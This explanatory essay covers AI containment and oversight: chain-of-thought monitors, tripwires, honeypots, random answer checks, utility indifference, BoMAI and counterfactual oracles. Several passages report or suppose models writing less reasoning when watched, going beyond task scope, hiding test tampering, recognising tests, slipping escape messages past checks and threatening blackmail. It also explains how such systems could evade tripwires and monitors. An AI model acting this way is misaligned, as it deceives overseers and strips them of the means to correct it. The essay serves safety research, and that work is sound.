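A few months later, OpenAI had a model with far more control, GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the company tested it on more than 13,000 tasks of this type. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra reached 60.9%. When the testers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only commands to its tools and no written reasoning.

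A monitor that was safe to announce when models couldn't control their reasoning therefore works better in secret once they can. A lack of alarms also becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, and OpenAI said its results did not mean that Astra routinely deceives users. But to the extent that the flags relied on written reasoning, a model that wrote less reasoning would also have produced fewer flags.

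*The AGI Containment Problem* requires that a programmer who inspects an AGI with a debugger, a tool for examining a running program, see the computation the AGI actually performed and not what it has decided to show. A chain of thought does not meet this requirement, because the model writes it. A model's *activations*, the numbers inside its network while it runs, come much closer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was deploying classifiers that look for signs of trouble in these numbers. Developers cannot simply read what activations mean, so they have to build the classifier from examples they already know to be dangerous or harmless, and it may miss a kind of danger that was not among them.

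### Out of reach and out of sight

Under the 2016 paper's rule, an AGI should be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail, even if it can examine the rest of itself. The rule covers intrusion detectors, which react if the AGI explores parts of its computer that it was not meant to use, and simple *assertions*, which are lines of code that stop a program when some condition is false.

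An assertion might, for instance, stop an AGI that uses more than 100 gigabytes of memory. If the AGI could delete that line, it could remove the limit. Even if it could only read the line, it would know to stay at 99 gigabytes, and it could then copy itself without being stopped by doing so in small pieces rather than all at once.

Tripwires are difficult to hide from a system that can read nearly all of its own code, because the unreadable part stands out. The system may infer that the tripwires are there, and the surrounding code may suggest what they protect. Only their details would then remain secret.

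Developers could get round this by inventing the check after the run. The same paper recommends making every run repeatable, so they could repeat one with extra instruments attached. The AGI could not have discovered the details of a check that nobody had yet thought of. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on 28 September 2026, includes a related measure. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it recommends keeping transcripts of what AI agents do in storage where records cannot be changed once written. Investigators can run new checks on old transcripts, but too late to stop what the agents did.

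Tripwires also depend on the people who respond to them. Bostrom worried that if a tripwire kept interrupting developers' work, they would grow impatient and might undermine the tripwire. If a tripwire fires on every dangerous run and 1% of harmless ones, and one run in 10,000 is dangerous, developers will see about 100 false alarms for each true one. After the first few dozen, they may stop looking closely.

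OpenAI has tried to deal with this by making shutdown the default. eWeek reports that the company halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Staff in a hurry therefore can't let a process continue just because they haven't found a reason to stop it. A dangerous process could still run for up to half an hour. Strict rules also cause delays, and in August OpenAI said that a significant number of its workloads remained paused until they met stricter security requirements. Bostrom worried about what developers would do after months of such delays, so a few weeks of compliance don't show whether he was right.

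### Honeypots

A honeypot adds temptation to a behavioural tripwire. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom compared this to the Garden of Eden, where eating from the forbidden tree revealed disobedience. They thought such traps were useful early in development but almost useless against a superintelligence.

A honeypot works only if the system doesn't realise that its overseers are watching that particular opportunity. The system can know the rule and the stated penalty, just as Adam and Eve knew the rule and had been told the penalty. An early system may see an open network port and use it, but a much more capable one would find it suspicious that people who had built an expensive Faraday cage had forgotten about a port.

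Announcing the rule makes a violation easier to interpret, because a system that hasn't been told to avoid a port might use it innocently to finish its task. But the announcement also draws attention to the port, and an intelligent system may suspect that overseers who specifically forbid a port are also watching it.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much the wording of a rule can matter. Financial Express reports that AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment with targets outside the tasks' scope. None of the models' commands reached a real system. Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain (the outside code that other programs rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, the behaviour became much less common.

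A loose reading of the rule may therefore explain part of the original result, but it cannot explain all of it, because Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. The result also suggests that forbidden opportunities can still expose misbehaviour in some of the most capable models of 2026. That fits the 2012 verdict, since these models are not superintelligent.

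Honeypots can also protect real gaps from a system that knows honeypots exist. If the overseers leave nine baited ports for every port they have overlooked, a system that cannot tell them apart has a 90% chance of being caught when it tries one. This works only if the system is unsure which ports are bait, and it deters the system instead of exposing it.

### Systems that pass every test

Suppose developers have 10,000 AI systems, of which 20% are unsafe. Half of the unsafe systems are aware of the tests and pass every one. The other half are unaware, and each test catches 80% of the unaware systems that remain. Safe systems always pass. The table gives the expected number of systems left after each stage.

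| Tests passed | Safe | Unsafe and unaware | Unsafe and aware | Chance that a remaining system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 13.0% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 0.32 | 1,000 | 11.1% |

After five tests, almost all the remaining unsafe systems are aware ones, which the tests cannot catch. The chance of danger is then about 11%, and further tests cannot bring it below 1,000 in 9,000, or one in nine. If every unsafe system had been unaware, five passes would have reduced the chance of danger to about 0.008%.

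If one developer thinks half of the unsafe systems are aware and another thinks almost none are, they would therefore interpret the same five passes very differently. The passes can't settle their disagreement, because both developers would expect to see them.

The example is simplified. Real awareness comes in degrees, and even a small failure rate among the aware systems would make long testing worthwhile. If each test caught 5% of them, 50 tests would reduce the chance of danger to about 1%. This assumes the tests are independent, meaning that an aware system that passed one would be no more likely than other aware systems to pass the next. Fifty variations on one recognisable test would not be independent.

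False alarms have the opposite effect. If every test wrongly rejected 5% of the safe systems while the aware unsafe systems kept passing, the number of safe systems would slowly fall. A system that passed 14 tests would be slightly more likely to be unsafe than one picked at random before testing began. After 20 tests, its chance of being unsafe would be about 26%. A demanding test programme can therefore leave developers with a higher proportion of unsafe systems than they started with, if the unsafe systems understand the programme better than the safe ones do.

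### Checking answers at random

Overseers can test an oracle's honesty by asking it questions they already know the answers to. If an oracle gives false answers to 1% of questions to further some aim of its own, and it cannot tell test questions from real ones, its chance of passing 1,000 checks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

Now suppose the oracle recognises 95% of the checks and always answers those truthfully. Only the other 5% can catch it, so each check has a 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, chance of doing so. The chance that it gets through 1,000 checks uncaught is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The overseers would need about 20,000 checks to be as confident as they were before, and about 100,000 if the oracle recognised 99%.

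An oracle has plenty of evidence for telling test questions from real ones. Test questions have known answers, so they tend to be about things already in books. People have little reason to ask an oracle something already known, so real questions tend to be about things nobody has yet worked out.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that overseers be prepared to check any answer and choose at random which ones to check. Under this scheme, the overseers ask only real questions. If they choose after the oracle has answered, the oracle cannot tell from the question whether they will check its answer, even if it knows the whole procedure, including the share of answers they check.

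The method catches repeated lying more reliably than a single lie. If the overseers check 5% of answers, they have a 99.4% chance of catching an oracle that has told 100 lies, a 64% chance of catching one that has told 20, and a 5% chance of catching one that has told a single lie. To deter a single lie, they would have to make the oracle's loss if caught at least 19 times its gain if not caught. They can't do this when the lie is the one that leads to the oracle's release.

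Being ready to check any answer is also demanding. Overseers who ask which share will do best next week can wait a week to find out. But if they ask which drug to develop, a proper check may take ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars. The oracle may realise that nobody will pay for that, whatever the official policy is. It can then tell the truth about shares and lie about drugs, because it can again predict which answers will go unchecked, which random selection was meant to prevent. Random checks therefore suit questions that the overseers could answer themselves with some effort, where the oracle mostly saves them work.

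### Retraining until the alarm stops

A tripwire that fires stops the system but does not repair it. The developers will usually change something, train the system again and check whether the tripwire fires again. Repeating this often enough may produce a safe system, or one that is still dangerous in a way the tripwire doesn't detect.

The odds of ending up with a dangerous system depend on how hard the underlying fault is to remove. Suppose each round of training produces a safe system 90% of the time, a dangerous system that sets off the tripwire 5% of the time, and a dangerous system that doesn't set it off 5% of the time. Developers who retrain until the tripwire is silent will end up with a dangerous system in about 5% of cases. Now suppose the fault is harder to remove, so that training produces a safe system only 5% of the time, a dangerous system that sets off the tripwire 90% of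 the time, and an undetected dangerous system 5% of the time. The same procedure now ends with a dangerous system in half of all cases. Although 5% of systems slip past the tripwire in both examples, its silence is much weaker evidence of safety when the fault is hard to remove.

This can happen without any system planning it. The same kind of selection produced the digital organisms that evolved to replicate slowly only while they were being checked. The effect is probably stronger when the alarm is part of the training, because training then pushes directly towards behaviour that doesn't set off the alarm.

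*Reinforcement learning* is a common training method in which a grader, often another model, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by altering the tests its program has to pass, and writes in its chain of thought that it is doing so. A grader that can read the chain of thought gives it a low score. The model can earn a higher score by solving the task honestly, or by altering the tests without writing about it, if the grader does not notice. Training reinforces either change, and the second leaves the developers with a model that still cheats but no longer mentions it in its chain of thought.

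This is the reason for one of OpenAI's September guidelines. The Indian Express reports that the company wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it. A monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, but the reasoning does not affect the score. OpenAI presents the guidelines as early contributions to *safety cases*, which use evidence to argue in a structured way that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, said the company had introduced safety cases. It also explained that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not.

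Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning has proved difficult in practice. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, describes cases in which the company broke its own rule by mistake. It calls direct grading of the chain of thought one of the clearest risks to monitoring, because models may learn to write misleading reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, explains that some graders could read the reasoning during part of the training of recent models. The review considers OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitoring, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. This suggests that graders that can see the reasoning do not always damage it measurably. But such measurements are least reliable in the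 most important case, when a model has learned to hide its reasoning well.

Hiding the chain of thought protects only that one source of evidence. The same guidelines tell developers to adjust their graders so that models lose reward for exploiting their test environments. Developers could hardly do without this ordinary training against bad behaviour, but it also favours exploits that the graders cannot detect. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The researchers then measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the results might partly reflect an improved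 ability to recognise tests, and the rates alone do not separate that effect from greater honesty.

New tests can fix this for a while. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. The failures were informative because nobody had trained the model against those tests. Once later models must pass the new evaluations before release, developers will again be selecting for models that pass them.

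Even if graders never see a model's reasoning, a company can still influence what that reasoning shows by choosing which version to release. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms in its chain-of-thought monitor. This choice favours a version that keeps suspicious thoughts out of its text. The effect is far weaker with ten versions than in reinforcement learning, which may score millions of attempts, but it grows with every version the company discards.

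Another recommendation in the September guidelines could have this effect. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. If developers measure recognition by looking for sentences such as "this is probably a test", a team whose model exceeds the threshold can get below it by finding a version that recognises fewer tests, or one that recognises just as many but does not write it down.

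## Making a system indifferent to an event

A system that knows about a tripwire tries to avoid it because it would lose something by being shut down. Other designs are meant to remove that loss, so that the system has no reason to act against the safeguard even if it knows everything about it.

*Calculated indifference* means adjusting a utility function so that the system gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, explained the method with an AI whose goals its makers do not fully know. Someone holds a detonator, ready to blow up the AI if it turns against them. This is little protection, because a capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI lost nothing by being blown up, its simplest plan would skip that step, and the explosives would still work.

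The makers could try giving destruction the same utility as a successful rebellion. To do that, they would need to know how much the AI valued rebellion, and if they knew that, they could make rebellion worthless to it instead. Armstrong's method doesn't require them to know this.

### The compensating term

Armstrong groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment when the explosives either detonate or fail. He leaves the utility of the worlds where they fail unchanged. In the worlds where they detonate, he replaces the original utility *u* with

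*v* = *u* − U₁ + U₀,

where U₁ is the expected original utility if the explosives detonate after that history, and U₀ is the expected original utility if they fail.

Suppose the AI's utility is 10 if the explosives fail and 0 if they detonate. The compensation is 10 − 0 = 10, so the AI now gets 10 either way. Suppose also that the explosives have a 50% chance of detonating, and that the AI could disable them but would lose 1 unit of utility by doing so. Under the original utility function, leaving them alone is worth 5 and disabling them is worth 9, so the AI disables them. Under the new one, leaving them alone is worth 10 and disabling them is still worth 9, so the AI leaves them alone, and it would do the same if disabling them lost it only 0.01.

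A fixed bonus of 10 would not be enough. If the AI's prospects improved until survival was worth 30, it would again lose 20 by being destroyed, and if they worsened until survival was worth 4, it would gain 6. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for a shutdown button, and warns that an agent with too large a bonus, and no way to press the button itself, might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would press it.

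Armstrong preferred the event to be a quantum measurement. The makers could, for example, pass the detonator's signal through a measurement that very rarely blocks it. The AI could not change the measurement's odds, and it would never be certain that the explosives would go off. If it were certain, it would have to divide zero by zero to calculate U₀.

Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, also considered penalising an agent for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button. They rejected this because the agent would still have a reason to look for kinds of influence the penalty did not cover. They thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its makers but cannot. The same objection applies to relying on boxes alone.

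### Changing values instead of beliefs

The makers could get the same behaviour by convincing the AI that the explosives always fail. The LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues against this because an AI that was becoming more intelligent might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. Since it would still prefer not to be blown up, it might try to correct those beliefs. Calculated indifference avoids this risk because it doesn't require the AI to believe anything false.

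In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove that the two approaches can produce identical behaviour. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair but receives the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads will do the same, because its bet only affects its reward if the coin lands tails. They call the second agent's behaviour *effective disbelief*. The proof requires that the agent cannot influence the event's probability.

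The main example is a robot at a concert that is supposed to give wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. Humans check the age of 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 if they have to correct its decision. Its best policy is to give everyone a wristband, which earns about 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging guests by their appearance.

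The programmers can fix this by rewarding the robot only for guests whom humans check. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough, even though it knows that 99% of guests go unchecked, because it gains nothing from cheating with unchecked guests. Ordinary random checks need a penalty large enough to outweigh the gains from undetected cheating, whereas this scheme removes those gains. It would fail if the robot could influence the checks, because the robot would then have a reason to direct them towards guests whose age it was sure of.

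### What an indifferent system neglects

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a good off-switch: the AI should want to keep the switch working, should not try to prevent people from pressing it, and should not try to make them press it. A compensating term does not make the AI want to keep the switch working.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The software can make the machines stop when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes slightly more work. With invented numbers, the agent's choice looks like this:

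| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 100 | 101 |
| Value if somebody does, before compensation | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 100 | 1,101 |
| Value if somebody does, after compensation | 100 | 101 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the button, however much damage they would do after a shutdown command, because the compensation cancels that damage. Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's own version, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), avoids this fault but still leads agents to take bad gambles, as if they held false beliefs.

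*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related gap. In a naive version of indifference, the compensation equals what the system would expect to earn once it reaches a point where people can press the button. The system may still have a reason to avoid ever reaching that point, or to turn itself into a system without a button.

Indifference can also make a system plan badly for a shutdown it knows is likely. In the model Soares and colleagues study, the agent acts before a shutdown exactly as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose such an agent runs a chemical plant and knows there is a 90% chance that its overseers will switch it off at noon. It may still start a reaction that somebody has to control at one o'clock, and leave no instructions for whoever takes over.

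The same model produces stranger behaviour when the agent can link the button to other events. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the compensation raises the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm does not make heads more likely. An agent that could not reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

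Armstrong's quantum measurement would defeat this trick, because the agent cannot make the measurement depend on the coin. But the agent would still plan as if the measurement will always block the signal. Soares and colleagues thought that reasoning differently about counterfactuals might remove the incentive to build the arm, but that it would be harder to stop the agent from neglecting the machinery. None of the utility functions they examined met all their requirements.

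A system that can rewrite itself may not stay indifferent. Armstrong expected an indifferent AI to replace its utility function with another indifferent one unless it had a special reason not to, but warned that this was not guaranteed. Armstrong and O'Rourke found that an agent would lose no expected reward by deleting a compensating term of this kind. They suggested making the compensation slightly imperfect, so the agent has a small reason to keep it.

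### Indifference to being read

An AI that is indifferent to explosives is easier to destroy, but somebody must first notice that it has become dangerous. Until then, such an oracle could still use its answers to manipulate people. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred to make an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers.

*AI indifference through utility manipulation* describes a way to make an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers. Each answer passes through a quantum process that has a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone sees it. The designers then adjust the oracle's utility function so that it assigns an answer the same value whether or not the process erases it.

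Suppose an oracle values accuracy but would also like to influence the world. An accurate answer is worth 5 to it whether or not anyone reads it. A manipulative answer is worth 50 if somebody reads it and 0 if the process erases it, since it works only through its reader. Without the adjustment, the oracle gives the manipulative answer. With the adjustment, the manipulative answer is worth 0 even when somebody reads it, so the oracle gives the accurate one. It does so even if the chance of erasure is one in a million and it knows this.

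The example works only because the oracle's objective already includes accuracy. If the objective covered only the effects of its answers, every answer would score the same after the adjustment, and the oracle would have no reason to choose a true one. The counterfactual oracle design gives the oracle a reason to be accurate by rewarding accuracy when nobody reads the answer.

### Short horizons

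Designers can also make a system indifferent to the distant future, without choosing a particular event. One method is *discounting*, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of γ, a reward *t* days away counts for γᵗ times its full value.

Heavy discounting can make slow plans nearly worthless to a system. If the discount factor γ is 0.5 per day and the system can receive a reward of at most 1 a day, all its possible rewards from the tenth day onwards are worth less than 0.002 today. It would not give up even 1% of today's reward for a plan that took ten days to produce any reward. But if rewards have no limit, a large enough one can outweigh the discount. A reward of a trillion in 30 days would still be worth about 931 today. A very fast system might also do a great deal of harm before the discount had much effect.

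Another objection in the 2012 paper is that short-term goals can be chained into long-term ones. Suppose a trading system cares only about today's and tomorrow's profits. On Monday it gets a larger budget to raise Tuesday's profit. On Tuesday it uses the budget to buy a company that will raise Wednesday's profit. After a year of such steps it might control a large part of the market, although it never cared about anything more than a day away.

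The chain depends on each day's goals extending into the next day. Episodic reward counts only the current task and ends at a fixed point, so the system gains nothing from a step whose only benefit comes in the next episode. The system could still gain from affecting the outside world before the current episode ends. A sealed room could prevent that.

### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a variant of AIXI that combines episodic reward with a sealed room. "Myopic" refers to the episodic reward.

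BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer sets the reward for all remaining steps to zero and ends the episode before the door opens. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

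The basic argument has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then the episode is over and the operator has already given all its rewards.
4. Nothing BoMAI does to the outside world can therefore help it get more reward in that episode.

BoMAI does not have to be ignorant of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists, even without observing it directly. BoMAI also remembers earlier episodes and learns from them, unlike a system that its overseers reset after each question. BoMAI may still try to manipulate the operator into giving it more reward, since it would receive that reward inside the room.

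#### Rewards in silicon

The third step has a weakness, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. BoMAI might evaluate whether it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the stored reward. One model of the world identifies the reward with the number the operator gives, while another identifies it with the number in memory, even after somebody has changed it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen.

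Cohen and colleagues deal with this through BoMAI's *prior*, the weight it gives each model before seeing any evidence. A model loses weight for every extra cell of memory it needs to predict the events of an episode. If rewards depend only on the room, a model doesn't have to compute changes in the outside world until the episode ends. A model in which outside events can change those rewards must compute those events before it can predict the rewards, which should take more memory.

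If each extra cell halves a model's weight and the second model needs 20 more cells, the first starts with about a million times as much weight, other things being equal. Evidence doesn't change that ratio as long as both models predict equally well. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) later extended the penalty to the number of internal states in a model's program, because a program can also use these to store information.

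#### What the theorem establishes

By the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with *benign* models approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. In a benign model, BoMAI's actions cannot change its reward for an episode through the outside world. By a separate theorem, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes and whose help it needs less and less.

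The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues tested a rough version of this assumption on a public leaderboard of learning agents. Among agents that scored above the median, those in larger environments used more memory. This result supports the assumption only weakly, because the theorem requires it to hold for every such model, and they presented the result only as a proof of concept.

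BoMAI's safety therefore depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. It can know about the room, the operator and the city outside, but it must not base its plans on the theory that tampering with its memory later would raise its present reward. The design gives that theory a low weight from the start, without hiding any facts from BoMAI.

The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI will become safe. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the mentor can quickly teach BoMAI that opening the door ends its reward. They expect BoMAI to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

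"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" also considers blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards, because it does not care what happens outside. The paper describes such a threat as hardly credible, since BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left the room. This argument is weaker if the operator does not realise which of his later actions would carry out the threat.

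Nobody can build BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The definition also guarantees that BoMAI's goal covers only the current episode, whereas developers who train a practical system have to find out whether training gave it that goal.

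## How a counterfactual oracle is scored

BoMAI's episode ends before its operator can leave the room, so nothing the operator does outside can raise BoMAI's reward. The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017 applies the same idea to answers. Its episode normally ends before anyone reads its answer. The only exceptions are rare episodes in which nobody will ever read the answer, and the oracle can earn a reward only in those.

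### Why an ordinary oracle sends the escape message

The oracle in their problem is arbitrarily intelligent and sits in a perfect box, but at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017), a single-author version of the proposal, recasts this as a cryptography problem. Alice asks the oracle questions. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees and wants a secret key that the oracle holds. If Eve learns the key, the oracle gets the maximum reward. Eve can stand for the part of Alice's mind that is open to manipulation, in which case the key is the argument that would persuade Alice to open the box.

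Alice can run automatic tests on an answer before she looks at it, and these should catch a message that openly states the key. But unless the tests are perfect, some message will pass them and still let Eve work out the key, and an arbitrarily intelligent oracle will find such a message.

In an ordinary design, Alice reads the answer, waits to see what happens and then rewards the oracle for accuracy. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the question is next month's wheat price. Because wheat prices are hard to predict, the oracle expects only 0.9 from its best honest forecast. An answer with the key hidden in it earns 1 once Eve decodes it, so the oracle sends that answer. Alice can't solve this by raising the reward for accuracy, because in this worst case a released oracle gets the maximum reward, however high she sets it.

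Even an oracle with no route out of its box may have a reason to influence its readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it words a prediction may phrase it in a way that makes it come true. But people who ask about future risks usually want a warning that leads somebody to prevent the harm. If Alice scored flood warnings by whether the predicted damage occurred, the oracle would lose reward every time a warning worked.

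### One question from start to finish

The counterfactual oracle handles a question as follows:

1. Alice chooses a quantity *F*, such as the price of wheat on 1 June, and specifies how a machine will measure it.
2. The oracle answers with a number *o*, which the system stores inside the box.
3. A random device decides whether the *erasure event* E happens. Its probability is low, for example 1 in 100.
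4. If E does not happen, the oracle immediately receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read *o*.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads *o*, and the oracle has no further contact with the outside world. On 1 June an automatic system looks up the wheat price in a source that Alice named beforehand, scores *o* against it and gives the oracle its reward. The episode then ends.

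The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(*F*, *o*).

R is the reward for the episode. I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, a formula that compares the answer *o* with the true value *F* and gives better answers higher numbers.

An oracle that cares only about the current episode gains nothing by hiding the key in its answer. If E does not happen, Eve may well find the key, but by then the oracle has received its reward of 0 and the episode is over. If E does happen, the episode is still open, but the key never leaves the box.

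The oracle can know all of this, including that people read 99 of every 100 answers, but it must not know in advance whether they will read a particular answer. If it were certain that they would, it would score 0 whatever it said, so it would have no reason to answer truthfully.

The oracle earns no reward for an answer that isn't scored, so the scheme does not need a penalty for lying. The concert robot is similar, since it earns rewards only for guests whom humans check.

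*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary oracle whose reward depends on how events turn out, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, which gives the oracle an incentive to influence the world. The diagram for a counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The answer affects only the first copy, and the reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world or to make self-fulfilling predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a later variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning.

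### Deriving the best answer

Write 𝔼 for an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability, and let *p* be the probability of E. The oracle's expected reward is

𝔼(R) = *p* · 𝔼(S(*F*, *o*) | E) + (1 − *p*) · 0.

The second term is always zero, and *p* scales every answer's score equally. So the oracle chooses the answer with the best expected score in the episodes that end in erasure, however rare they are.

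A common scoring rule is the negative of the squared error, S(*F*, *o*) = −(*F* − *o*)². Let *m* = 𝔼(*F* | E), the expected value of *F* given that E happens. Because nobody reads *o* in that case, *m* is the same whatever the oracle answers. The error *F* − *o* is the sum of *F* − *m* and *m* − *o*. When one squares this sum and takes the average, the cross term drops out, because *F* − *m* averages zero:

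𝔼((*F* − *o*)² | E) = 𝔼((*F* − *m*)² | E) + (*m* − *o*)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about *F* itself, which no answer can reduce. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when *o* = *m*. The best answer is therefore

*o* = 𝔼(*F* | E).

Suppose that, after an erasure, the wheat price is equally likely to be 200 or 220. An answer of 210 has an expected squared error of 100, and an answer of 215 has one of 125. With a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, their expected rewards are −1 and −1.25. Making erasures rarer would shrink the difference, but 210 would still have the higher expected reward.

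A *proper scoring rule* rewards predictions so that the predictor's expected reward is highest when it reports what it expects. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a profit of 100 and otherwise makes nothing, so its expected profit is 10. If Alice penalises the absolute error instead of its square, an answer of 10 has an expected penalty of 18, while an answer of 0 has an expected penalty of 10. The oracle would therefore answer 0, which leaves out the company's only chance of a profit.

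#### A recipe for proper rules

Armstrong gives a formula that produces a proper rule from any smooth curve *g* that bends upwards everywhere:

S(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) · *g*′(*o*),

where *g*′(*o*) is the slope of the curve at *o*. To get the expected score, replace *F* with *m*. The result is the height, at *m*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *o*. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the expected score is highest when *o* = *m*, and it then equals *g*(*m*).

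With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the formula gives 2*Fo* − *o*², which differs from the squared-error rule only by −*F*². Armstrong treats the difference as harmless because the oracle cannot influence *F*². That is correct for a fixed question in an erased episode, but not when the oracle also chooses what to predict.

For example, Alice might ask which of three candidates is most likely to win an election, and with what probability. *F* is then 1 if the candidate the oracle names wins and 0 otherwise. The candidates' true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. The table gives the oracle's best expected score in an erased episode for each candidate it could name.

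| Candidate's chance of winning | Score under 2*Fo* − *o*² | Score under −(*F* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.16 |

An oracle scored by 2*Fo* − *o*² names the favourite, but one scored by squared error names the candidate least likely to win, because it can predict that candidate's result most confidently. For questions of this kind, Armstrong requires a *g* that increases with *o*, as *o*² does for probabilities.

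### A prediction that changes the profit

In the same paper, Armstrong considers companies whose profits depend partly on the oracle's predictions. If people read the prediction, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit. Something like this might happen if investors put money into companies with good forecasts.

Take a company that will make 6 if nobody publishes a prediction. If Alice publishes a prediction of 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Other predictions lead to other profits:

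| Published prediction | Resulting profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 13.2 | 1.8 |

The counterfactual oracle answers 6 because that is the profit in the only episodes that count towards its reward. Alice usually reads the answer, and the profit is then 7.8. The oracle's answer is wrong in those cases, but the error doesn't reduce its reward.

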